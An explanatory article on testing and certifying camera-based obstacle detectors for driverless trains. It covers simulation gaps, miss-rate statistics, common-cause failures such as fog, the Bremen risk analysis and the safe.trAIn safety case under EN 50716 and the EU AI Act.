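If a detector misses nearly the same scenes in simulation as in reality, combining simulated results with 200 real scenes can give an estimate as precise as one from more than 800 real scenes alone. Simulated results make the estimate less precise than the real scenes alone if the detector misses different scenes in simulation. Developers improve the estimate more by making the simulator reproduce known misses than by running it for longer.

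Testers can limit the effect of a poor simulator by giving it less weight. They multiply both simulated miss rates by whichever number between 0 and 1 gives the smallest margin. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 4.6% and a margin of 2.5 points, so weighting barely helps. With no shared misses, the best weight would be close to zero, and testers would in effect ignore the simulation.

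The same example shows that a gap is hard to establish. The two versions disagreed in seven scenes, and in six of those the detector missed the obstacle only in the real version. If each disagreement were equally likely to be a miss in either version, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A developer whose simulator passes a comparison on 200 scenes therefore can't conclude that there is no gap.

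### When the correction goes wrong

The margin of 2.6 points accounts only for chance variation. It is valid only if the matched scenes are a fair sample of the situations in the large simulation, which is difficult to arrange on a railway. Testers can stage a dummy on a closed test track on a dry day far more easily than on a main line in a snowstorm, so their matched scenes will tend to be the easy ones.

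Suppose the detector misses 1.6% of obstacles in simulated clear weather and 5.6% in simulated snow, and snow makes up 10% of the large simulation, so the overall miss rate is 2.0%. The matched scenes are all in clear weather, where the real miss rate is 2.5 points higher than the simulated one. Adding 2.5 points in both conditions gives an estimate of 8.1% in snow and 4.5% overall. But real snow sticks to the lens, which the simulation leaves out, so the true gap in snow might be 20 points. The real miss rate would then be 25.6% in snow, about three times the estimate, and 6.25% overall.

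Testers should therefore measure the gap separately for each important condition and then combine the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. This takes many more real tests. If one in ten of the 200 matched scenes has snow, testers have only 20 scenes for measuring the gap in snow, where it is probably largest. If no matched scenes have snow, it is more honest to leave snow out of both the estimate and the operational design domain (ODD) than to apply the correction from clear weather.

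The scenes used for the final measurement also have to be new to both the detector and the simulator. Engineers use a mismatch to improve the simulator, for example by changing the brightness of virtual clothing until the detector responds as it did on the track. After that, the same scenes can't provide a fair measure of the gap between simulated and real results, just as a model can't be fairly tested on its training images.

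The gap between simulated and real results depends on the detector as well as the simulator. A retrained detector may rely more on texture, which the simulator draws badly, or on outlines, which it draws well. After retraining, testers should therefore repeat at least some of the matched scenes before applying the old correction.

### What simulation is good evidence for

Simulation is most convincing when it reveals a fault whose cause doesn't depend on realistic images, such as the coarse map in the Munich shunting runs. Testers can act on such a fault without knowing how much simulated results differ from real ones, and one failed run can be enough to find it.

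Simulation also works well for regression tests, in which developers rerun the same scenes after each software change to see whether anything has stopped working. A simulator can repeat a scene exactly, while on real track the light and the dummy's position change between runs. If the new version misses a person that the old one found, the software change is the likely cause. Developers then have to check whether the failure also occurs with real data, and they can start with similar scenes.

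A third use is comparing versions of a detector. Suppose version A misses 200 of 10,000 simulated obstacles and version B misses 150, with 110 missed only by A and 60 only by B. B's miss rate is then 0.5 percentage points lower, give or take about 0.3. In 200 real scenes, that difference would be a single obstacle, which testers couldn't distinguish from chance. The comparison is valid even if the simulated miss rates are wrong, as long as they differ from the real rates by about the same amount for both versions.

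That condition can fail if one version was trained on images from the simulator used for the test. It may have learned how the simulator renders people, and would then beat the other version in the test without being better on real track. Developers who train on synthetic data should therefore test with a different simulator, or at least confirm large improvements on real recordings.

Simulation alone is weak evidence for a miss rate, a detection range or performance in simulated weather that testers haven't compared with real weather. Testers need simulation less for measuring false alarms, because real footage of clear track is easy to record and contains stains, weeds and odd shadows that a virtual track may lack.

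A simulation in which the detector never fails is also weak evidence that the detector is safe. In the worked example, six of the ten real misses didn't occur in the simulator. Simulating those six scenes a thousand times might never reproduce the misses, because the simulator may lack whatever caused the detector to fail.

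## From test results to a rate of missed obstacles

Testing measures the share of obstacles a detector misses, while a railway sets its tolerable hazard rate (THR) in dangerous failures per hour. To convert the share into an hourly rate, engineers need to know how uncertain the measured share is and how often trains meet obstacles. If a train has several detection channels, engineers also need to know how often all the channels miss the same obstacle.

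### Tests without a miss

A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a clean record doesn't prove that its miss rate is zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where 3 is again the rounded logarithm of 20. After n passes without a miss, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n.

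Showing a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests with no misses. Allowing one miss raises the number to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. Testers have to choose the number in advance, because adding tests after a failed series until the result passes weakens the guarantee. The tests also have to be independent, so successive frames of one approach don't count as separate tests.

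A detector that only just meets the limit will probably fail such a test. One that misses 1 obstacle in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of driving. If trains run for T hours without a dangerous failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour by driving alone therefore takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years. A fleet of 226 trains, the number on order for Copenhagen, would need about 20 years at 18 hours a day. After each software change, developers would have to show that the earlier hours still counted.

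The trains would spend nearly all of this time on clear track. If a train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours, 3 × 10⁷ hours contain only 30,000 encounters. Testers could stage 30,000 encounters instead, which at ten minutes each would take about seven months of round-the-clock testing. But this works only if the staged encounters have the same mix of weather, objects and distances as real ones.

### Weighting by exposure

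Testers can also measure the miss rate separately in each condition and combine the results:

hazard rate = obstacle encounters per hour × sum over all conditions of (share of time × miss rate).

In this invented example, a train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours:

| Condition | Share of time | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Everything else | 98% | 0.001 | 0.00098 |
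| Total | 100% | | 0.00498 |

The hazard rate is 0.001 × 0.00498, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 50 times a limit of 10⁻⁷. Fog causes 80% of the misses although it is present only 2% of the time. Halving the miss rate outside fog would only reduce the hazard rate to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, while keeping the train in the depot in fog would reduce it to about 1 × 10⁻⁶.

The share of time is the right weight only if obstacles are equally common in every condition. They often aren't, because trees fall mostly in storms and people cross the line mostly by day. If encounters in the example were twice as frequent in fog as at other times, the hazard rate would rise to 9 × 10⁻⁶.

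The number of encounters per hour may be the hardest figure to obtain, because accident records include the people a train hit but not those who got out of the way. The hazard rate is proportional to this figure, so if the estimated number of encounters is ten times too low, the estimated hazard rate will be too.

### Two cameras in the same fog

A second detection channel, with its own sensor and software, reduces the hazard rate because an obstacle goes unreported only if both channels miss it. Squaring the average miss rate to estimate how often this happens assumes that both channels have that miss rate and miss obstacles independently. Under that assumption, the hazard rate in the example would be 0.00498² × 0.001, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within the limit of 10⁻⁷.

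This calculation is wrong if fog affects both channels at the same time. The correct method is to square the miss rate within each condition and then average:

0.001 × (0.02 × 0.2² + 0.98 × 0.001²) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is 32 times the first result and eight times the limit. Engineers call fog a common cause because it makes both channels worse at the same time. The table shows the effect of adding more channels of the same kind.

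| Channels | Using the average miss rate | Calculated within each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the right-hand column may be too favourable, because it is calculated as if all fog were equally dense. On the days with the densest fog, each camera will miss more than 20% of obstacles, so the two miss rates will rise at the same time.

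Adding a different type of sensor can help more than adding a second camera. Suppose a radar misses 2% of obstacles in any weather, four times the camera's average. Combined with one camera, it gives a hazard rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁷ for two cameras. The radar helps more because it works as well in fog as in clear weather, and fog is when a camera is most likely to miss an obstacle.

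### The Bremen risk analysis

The most detailed published calculation of this kind for railways comes from a group led from the University of Bremen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analysed GoA4 freight trains that run on open lines and detect obstacles only with cameras. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) corrected and extended the work later that year. The group's project was about aircraft, but they switched to freight trains because they lacked suitable data on obstacle detection for aircraft.

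The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. Each channel has its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring. A component called a voter compares the two channels' results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear, so an obstacle normally goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

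The group proposes five steps for calculating how often that happens:

1. Draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could make a module report clear track when there is an obstacle.
2. Test each channel statistically to estimate its miss rate.
3. Test whether the two channels in a module make their mistakes independently.
4. Build a probabilistic model of the module and calculate how often it misses an obstacle.
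5. Combine three modules and calculate the hazard rate of the whole system.

The model in step 4 is a Markov chain, which lists the states a module can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the next. For example, once the camera has delivered an image with an obstacle, the network either reports the obstacle or misses it. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths on which the module gives a wrong result without a warning. The group left the channels' miss rates as symbols, so the output is a formula that engineers can later fill in with measured values.

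In this model, faults in the cameras and voters hardly matter, and a module's miss rate is practically the product of its channels' miss rates. The group assumes that the voter and the other software meet the requirements of SIL 4. It also assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that a train meets an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day. The results are as follows:

| System | Calculation | Hazard rate per hour |
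|---|---|---|
| One module | 2/24 × 0.04² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2/24 × 0.04⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 2/24 × 0.04⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first paper gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which doesn't match its own inputs, and the later report corrected it.

The group set the limit at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which it assigns to SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The rate for a detector with three modules is far below this limit, so Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a detector could already be certified for freight trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. Peleska and colleagues call the results preliminary and say real certification would need concrete risk figures.

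The group set the speed limit at 120 km/h because it found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains, so the limit isn't evidence that cameras are good enough at that speed. At a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train needs 794 m to stop from 120 km/h, and with the camera assumed earlier, a person at that distance is only 11 pixels tall. The assumed miss rate of 4% would have to hold for people who appear this small in the image.

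The design also makes false alarms more likely, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel independently raised a false alarm on 2% of images of clear track, at least one would do so on 11% of images. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every second. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, argues that an automatic system has to decide whether a potential obstacle poses a risk, because emergency braking for every one would make operation very inefficient.

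Peleska and colleagues suggest accepting the result of any two modules that agree, once the channels have improved. This would prevent many unnecessary stops, but the system would then miss an obstacle whenever two of the three modules did. By their formula, each channel could miss at most about 2.5% of obstacles for the system to stay within the limit.

### Testing a network class by class

The simplest way to measure a channel's miss rate is to run the channel on a large random sample of labelled images. Peleska and colleagues calculate that 367,702 images are enough to measure a rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence. They cite an estimate that showing a miss rate of 10⁻¹² with a single network would take 10¹³ images. Their sample can be much smaller because they rely on six channels, so no single channel has to be very good.

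They warn, however, that images in a plain random sample may look varied to a person but all test the same kind of case, because a network may group images differently from people. They therefore group images by the network's behaviour. Two images belong to the same class if a gradual path connects them along which the network's answer stays the same, and the answer is right for both or wrong for both.

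Testers then estimate what share of images falls into each class. The channel's miss rate is the total share of images in classes where the network overlooks an obstacle, plus an allowance for classes they haven't seen yet.

To estimate how many images this takes, the group uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every picture in a series. Their example has ten types of obstacle, with at most two in view at once, which gives 55 combinations. They assume three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each combination, or 330 classes. If misses and false alarms each make up 2% of images, every class will have appeared after an average of 52,617 random images.

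In the group's simulations, a batch of 90,000 images always included every class. Five batches give an upper limit of about 2.1% on the miss rate, with 99.9% confidence. They total 450,000 images, only slightly more than the plain random sample needs.

All these class numbers are invented, and the group had tested its method for finding classes only on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A network for railway images could have many more classes. With ten times as many, each a tenth as common, it would take about 720,000 images on average to see every class, so each batch would need at least that many. Successive video frames wouldn't count as separate images here either.

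### Do the channels fail independently?

If the six channels were independent, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the hazard rate would still be 8 × 10⁻⁸, just within the limit. The conclusion on SIL 3 therefore depends much more on the assumption of independence than on the 4% miss rate.

The group accepts bad weather as an unavoidable common cause of camera failure, but expects the failure to be detectable. In fog, successive images look the same and contain no recognisable shapes, and in a snowstorm they look like random noise. At least one channel in a module should detect this and report a fault, which can trigger an emergency stop.

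This is convincing for dense fog but less so for thin fog. With a visibility of 1,000 m, a mast 100 m away keeps 74% of its contrast, while a person 794 m away keeps 9%. The image still contains many recognisable shapes, so the check might find nothing wrong even though all six cameras could miss the person. The table shows what happens if fog is present 2% of the time and the check doesn't detect it. The average miss rate per channel is 4% in every row.

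| Miss rate per channel in fog | Miss rate per channel otherwise | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20% | 3.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

A test that measures only the average can't distinguish these cases. In the third row, bringing the hazard rate down to the limit would require the check to stop the train in 99.6% of the cases in which all six channels miss an obstacle.

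The second possible common cause is that two channels evaluate images in a similar way. To test for this, the group proposes using software to identify which pixels led to each channel's result. A chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether two quantities are related, then compares these pixels over many images. If the two channels' pixels are related, developers have to retrain the network or change its structure.

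This test could reveal that two channels rely on the same detail, but passing it doesn't prove that they miss different obstacles. Two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a distant person in dark clothing because there is too little contrast for either. A more direct test would run all six channels on the same encounters and count how often they all miss the same obstacle.

At two encounters a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing that the system meets this limit takes 2.5 million encounters without such a miss. A train would need about 3,400 years to have that many encounters, as long as it would take to prove the rate by driving alone. The group's much smaller test is sufficient only because the group assumes independence.

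Testers can reduce the number by concentrating on the conditions most likely to affect all the channels. If fog is present 2% of the time, about 50,000 encounters in fog without a joint miss would show that joint misses in fog alone don't exceed the limit. That is still a lot of testing, and other common causes, such as low sun, would need their own tests.

The group itself also raises a formal objection. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against systematic errors such as those from poor training data. The group therefore proposes also using ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which take such errors into account.

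### What if the test images leave something out?

Peleska and colleagues accept that it is very hard to argue that a random sample of images is representative. They respond by covering every class, which shows that the tests exercise everything the network is known to do. But the share of images in each class still reflects the image collection rather than the railway. In the earlier fog example, if only 0.2% of the images were taken in fog instead of 2%, testers would measure an average miss rate of 0.14% when the true rate was 0.5%, even with every class present.

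The group also expects that testers will still need many altered or artificial images after real obstacle datasets become available. Testers would then also have to correct for the simulation gap.

The group cautiously counts every image outside the known classes as a miss. In its simulations, an unknown class that made up one image in 10,000 would have appeared in every batch, but one at one in 100,000 was absent from one of the five batches. The group therefore takes one in 100,000 as the upper limit on how common such images could be, and considers it acceptable. The 3/n rule supports this figure, since finding no unknown class in 450,000 images gives an upper limit of about one in 150,000 with 95% confidence.

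Missing one obstacle in 100,000 because it is unfamiliar is negligible for a single channel that already misses 2 to 4% of obstacles. But an object that is new to one channel may be new to all six, and if they all missed one obstacle in 100,000 for this reason, the hazard rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the limit. The conventional channels may reduce this risk because they don't depend on trained examples, but testers would have to confirm that with unfamiliar objects.

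The limit also applies only to images from the same source as the test images. If the collection has no images of a sofa on the track, a random sample from it won't include one, however large the sample is.

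## How the evidence is assembled for approval

Developers who want approval for a driverless train must turn their test results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the train is safe enough for a stated use. An independent assessor then examines the safety case. Railways have long used this process for signalling equipment and conventional software, but trained models don't fit the rules well. The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, drew up a trial safety case for an obstacle detector, and several of its partners have published their conclusions.

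### Standards and the common safety method

Three European standards matter most:

- EN 50126 sets out the life cycle of a railway system, including when developers analyse risks and set safety requirements.
- EN 50129 describes the safety case. Its core is the technical safety report, which explains why the design works correctly and what happens when parts of it fail.
- EN 50716 covers software and replaced the older EN 50128. It lists development techniques and rates each one for every safety integrity level (SIL).

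European law adds a common safety method for judging risks, in Regulation 402/2013. It offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why none of them is easy for obstacle detection:

- Developers can follow an accepted code of practice, but no such code exists for safety-critical machine learning, on railways or elsewhere.
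- They can compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe. Driverless metros run on protected track, so they aren't similar enough. A human driver could serve as the reference, but nobody has measured drivers' performance well.
- They can estimate the risk explicitly, from how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be. Published estimates for automated driving functions range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

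An independent assessment body checks how the developers applied the method. With conventional technology, assessors mostly check a system against rules. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the assessor TÜV Rheinland on safe.trAIn, Röhrig (2025) finds that assessing trained models relies more on expert judgement, so the outcome depends much more on the assessor's expertise.

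### How the AI Act applies to trains

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality and robustness. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write that the Act's requirements must feed directly into the development and approval of such railway systems. Under the version adopted in 2024, the requirements feed into that process less directly.

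Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. If a product falls under a Section A law, such as the one on lifts, the high-risk duties apply directly to its AI safety components. The rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797, is in Section B. Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products, mainly the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a review clause and some amendments to other laws. One of these amendments changes the rail directive to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes railway rules on AI safety components.

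The Act's high-risk duties would therefore apply to a train manufacturer through future railway rules, not through the Act alone. Until then, the binding requirements come from railway law. Preparing for these duties early, as Siemens Mobility did, is still sensible. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so developers should check the consolidated wording of Article 2(2) and Annex I before relying on this exemption.

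### Where trained models don't fit

Röhrig finds that the common safety method, EN 50126 and EN 50129 all apply unchanged to the train as a whole, even if some components use machine learning. The conflict is with the software standard, EN 50716, which rates AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation either way for software that needs only basic integrity, the level below SIL 1.

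"Not recommended" isn't a ban. Developers can depart from the standard if they justify it for their application, and they can borrow measures from newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. But they have to prove for their own system that these measures are effective enough for the SIL, because no general package of measures exists. They would also fail to meet many other requirements of EN 50716. Thomas and Conrad describe three problems:

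- **Traceability:** Each requirement should lead to a specific part of the software. A rule such as "report an obstacle if five lidar points lie in the clearance gauge" corresponds to a few lines of conventional code. A trained model spreads its behaviour over a huge number of parameters that nobody can match to individual requirements.
- **Coverage:** Testers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, because untested code may do something unintended. A network runs nearly the same code for every image, so a single random image can achieve high coverage without revealing anything.
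- **Verification:** Reviewers can read a program and look for errors. They can't do this with a trained model, although they can still test it.

The argument therefore has to rely more on testing, even though tests of a complex system can never cover every scenario. Faults are also harder to remove. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a developer who retrains a model to detect people in white coats may find that it now misses people it used to detect. For this reason, the project added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report to cover the remaining uncertainty, especially dangerous failures that tests revealed but developers couldn't fix.

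Thomas and Conrad suggest splitting the operational design domain (ODD) into micro-ODDs, like those in the Munich shunting tests, and writing requirements and tests for each. They expect this to bring a trained component to roughly basic integrity, or perhaps SIL 1. The architecture has to provide the remaining integrity, for example through a conventional program that checks the model's output. Such a check is promising for slow trains. On a fast train, it would also have to detect obstacles far ahead, and the lidar check described earlier could detect a 0.5 m box only up to about 128 m away.

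### A target of one miss in a hundred

safe.trAIn assumed a regional train running without a driver on open lines. Its detector had two tasks, to find people on the track and to find large objects that could endanger the passengers. The project divided the area ahead into three zones. In the outermost zone, the system only observes objects. In the warning zone it prepares to react, and any object in the danger zone around the clearance gauge triggers an immediate response.

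The target was a probability of failure on demand of 1%, which means missing at most one dangerous obstacle in a hundred. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2. They chose probability of failure on demand as the measure because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

At exactly one encounter a year, a miss rate of 1% gives 0.01 / 8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. This is just outside the SIL 2 range in the hourly table given earlier, and encounters would have to be at least 14 months apart to bring it inside. At the two encounters a day that the Bremen analysis assumed, the hazard rate would be 730 times as high. The two assumptions aren't quite comparable, because the Bremen analysis also counted degraded images, but they show how much the hazard rate depends on the estimated frequency of encounters.

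A target failure probability of 1% is at least practical to test. By the calculation in the previous section, 299 independent encounters without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it. Meller and colleagues calculate the failure probability as 1 minus recall, which works only if testers measure recall per encounter rather than per image.

Comparisons with human drivers provide limited support for the target. Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 thesis that estimates a driver's error probability at 1%. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 accident study which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. These figures measure different things, since a driver may notice a person and still be unable to stop. Thomas and Conrad think such data could justify much lower requirements, if authorities and the public accept them.

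The two final reports also disagree about an earlier risk study, ATO-Risk. Meller and colleagues write that it confirmed SIL 2. Röhrig considers its results only partly applicable, because the study relaxes safety requirements because of protective barriers that staff test periodically. He finds this approach unsuitable for a detector whose errors are mostly systematic.

### The five pillars

The safety argument has five parts, which the project calls pillars. The last column of the table draws on Röhrig's assessment and on the Siemens paper *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025).

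| Pillar | What it involves | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable development process | basing each step on the ODD and a list of AI-related concerns | the project didn't examine whether its software tools were reliable enough |
| Unconventional redundancy | combining different sensors and detection methods | whether the combination performs better than its parts |
| Understanding the causes of decisions | mapping which pixels influenced a decision | people interpret these maps subjectively |
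| Testing | using real and synthetic data | whether the tests were representative and numerous enough |
| Monitoring in operation | recognising inputs unlike the training data | the project didn't demonstrate a reliable method |

The reports contradict each other on whether the architecture combines trained detectors with conventional ones for redundancy. Meller and colleagues write that it does, but Röhrig writes that the project considered this combination and didn't implement it. Siemens Mobility's list of the test system's components supports Röhrig, because the detectors for track, people and large objects all use AI. The difference matters because trained detectors may share blind spots that a conventional one would not have.

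The pixel maps in the third pillar can show when a detector is reacting to the wrong thing, such as a blurred face instead of a person. The project measured how much each map overlapped the labelled object. Someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough, and a detector can respond to the right pixels and still give the wrong answer.

### The virtual test field

Siemens Mobility considered real test runs in regular service too limited and laborious, so the project gathered its evidence in a virtual test field. For each test, software loads data from a central store, runs the detector on them and calculates scores. It then passes the scores to a program that manages the evidence for the safety case. No step moves a virtual train in response to the detector, so the tests appear to replay fixed data and can't show whether the train would stop in time.

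The test field combined real recordings with synthetic scenes. Siemens Mobility recorded a test vehicle approaching dummy people and cars on a freight railway's site in Berlin-Spandau, and another partner generated the synthetic scenes. Neither final report gives the number of real and synthetic tests or the detector's recall. The real recordings could cover only hazards that staff could stage at one site, so tests of most other conditions presumably relied on synthetic data. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that the project couldn't show it had controlled the gap between synthetic and real data.

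The test data also arrived late. The partners extended the project by three months, and the assessors could not start their trial assessment until near its end.

The project's most practical result may be software that repeats the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case whenever developers change the model or its data. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, AutomatedTrain similarly tests each software release in a laboratory before trying it on a train. The final check still needs new scenes, because developers will have chosen versions that do well on the repeated tests.

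### One robustness concern from start to finish

The first pillar uses a method that Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, developed for the project. A concern is a weakness specific to AI that could make a system unsafe, such as wrong labels or poor robustness. safe.trAIn listed 22 of them. Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on the model that marks the track in camera images:

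1. They name the concern, in this case a lack of robustness.
2. They break it down into three goals. Experts must justify leaving out deliberate attacks, the model must cope with the difficult conditions in the ODD, and a search must find no unknown weaknesses.
3. They turn each goal into a requirement that a test can answer with yes or no. For the second goal, the model's score on images of each condition i must reach a threshold: score(i) ≥ threshold(i) for every i. The conditions are sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image.
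4. They choose a method and attach the evidence. Developers alter real images to imitate each condition, run the model and record its score. If the score is too low, they improve the model and measure again.

Suppose the threshold for fog is an overlap of 0.80 with the annotators' labels, and the model scores 0.76. Developers retrain it with additional foggy images, and the score rises to 0.83. They can attach this result to the safety case, but they also have to repeat the tests for the other conditions, because retraining may have lowered those scores.

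Schnitzer and colleagues give no thresholds, leaving them to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They warn that fixed limits for individual components could create false confidence. This is probably the weakest part of the evidence, because nothing connects the score for the track to the target of missing at most 1% of obstacles.

On straight, level track, the share of track pixels beyond a distance D is (D₀/D)², where D₀ is the distance to the nearest visible point. If that point is 20 m away, only 4% of the track's pixels lie beyond 100 m. A model that marked the track perfectly up to 100 m and missed everything beyond would score 0.96, although a train at 100 km/h needs 551 m to stop.

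Because the requirement treats each condition separately, it can also miss failures in combinations such as rain at night.

### When the list is incomplete

If the model meets every threshold, the safety case presents it as robust, but the evidence covers only the listed conditions. The white-painted rails mentioned earlier are in none of the six groups. A model that had never encountered them could fail to detect the track, even though an assessor who checked the safety case line by line would find evidence for every requirement.

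Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that it is hard to show that the list of conditions is complete, so they added the search for unknown weaknesses. The search helps, but if it finds nothing, it may have covered the wrong cases. It is also hard to show that the list of 22 concerns is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer treat it as a starting point and recommend adding to it for each application.

If the lists are incomplete, the train needs a monitor that recognises unfamiliar situations in operation. But this was among the things the project couldn't demonstrate. Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns that remained open:

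- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in edge cases, which requires reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs
- uncertainty in the model's output, which the project did not address
- gradual changes in the data during operation, for which methods exist but the project hadn't applied them

The project's argument requires sufficient control of every relevant concern. By that rule, it didn't demonstrate that the detector was safe.

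Another concern is that the meaning of "obstacle" might change over time. Trains stay in service for decades, and e-scooters became common within a few years. Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed this concern because people won't evolve during a train's lifetime, which is true but doesn't account for new kinds of objects.

### Are the rules or the evidence holding up approval?

The suppliers emphasise the lack of suitable rules. Meller and colleagues write that there are no standards or established processes for developing AI-based perception, and no guidelines for assessing it. Zeller and Schnitzer see the unresolved problem as how to link AI with the railway's approval process in a practical way. The standards institute DIN, another partner, takes a similar view. *Safe.trAIn*, the final report by Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), credits the project with creating the prerequisites for deploying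 driverless regional trains.

Röhrig's report, also dated 30 September 2025, is much less optimistic. He writes that first tests showed the detection performance was not yet sufficient for the intended use, and that the safety case was unconvincing in many respects. His criticisms include the choice of thresholds and the difficulty of applying an error rate measured in tests to real operation. He suggests that limited resources and data may be partly responsible.

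Meller and colleagues describe the verdict more favourably, reporting that the assessors found the approach plausible and comprehensible but had reservations because the system was a prototype. The accounts are compatible, because Röhrig also calls the basic method promising. He approves of how the project built its argument but not of the evidence in it.

The project was also a less demanding test than a real approval would be. TÜV Rheinland led the work on the requirements and then took part in the trial assessment. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes the company in a similar double role, deriving test criteria and assessing an example safety case. That makes sense in research, but a railway seeking approval would want an assessor who hadn't helped to set the criteria.

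Röhrig agrees with the suppliers that EN 50716 has strengthened reservations about AI on railways. Even under a more permissive standard, this detector would not have been ready for approval, because it didn't detect obstacles well enough. Better test results would not be enough to decide on approval either, until there is agreement on how much evidence a given SIL requires. Röhrig expects that developers will have to build a separate argument for each application and assessors will have to examine each one individually.

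Without waiting for new standards, suppliers could narrow the disagreement by publishing the number of encounters in each condition and the number of obstacles the detector missed. An assessor could then compare the results directly with the 1% target.
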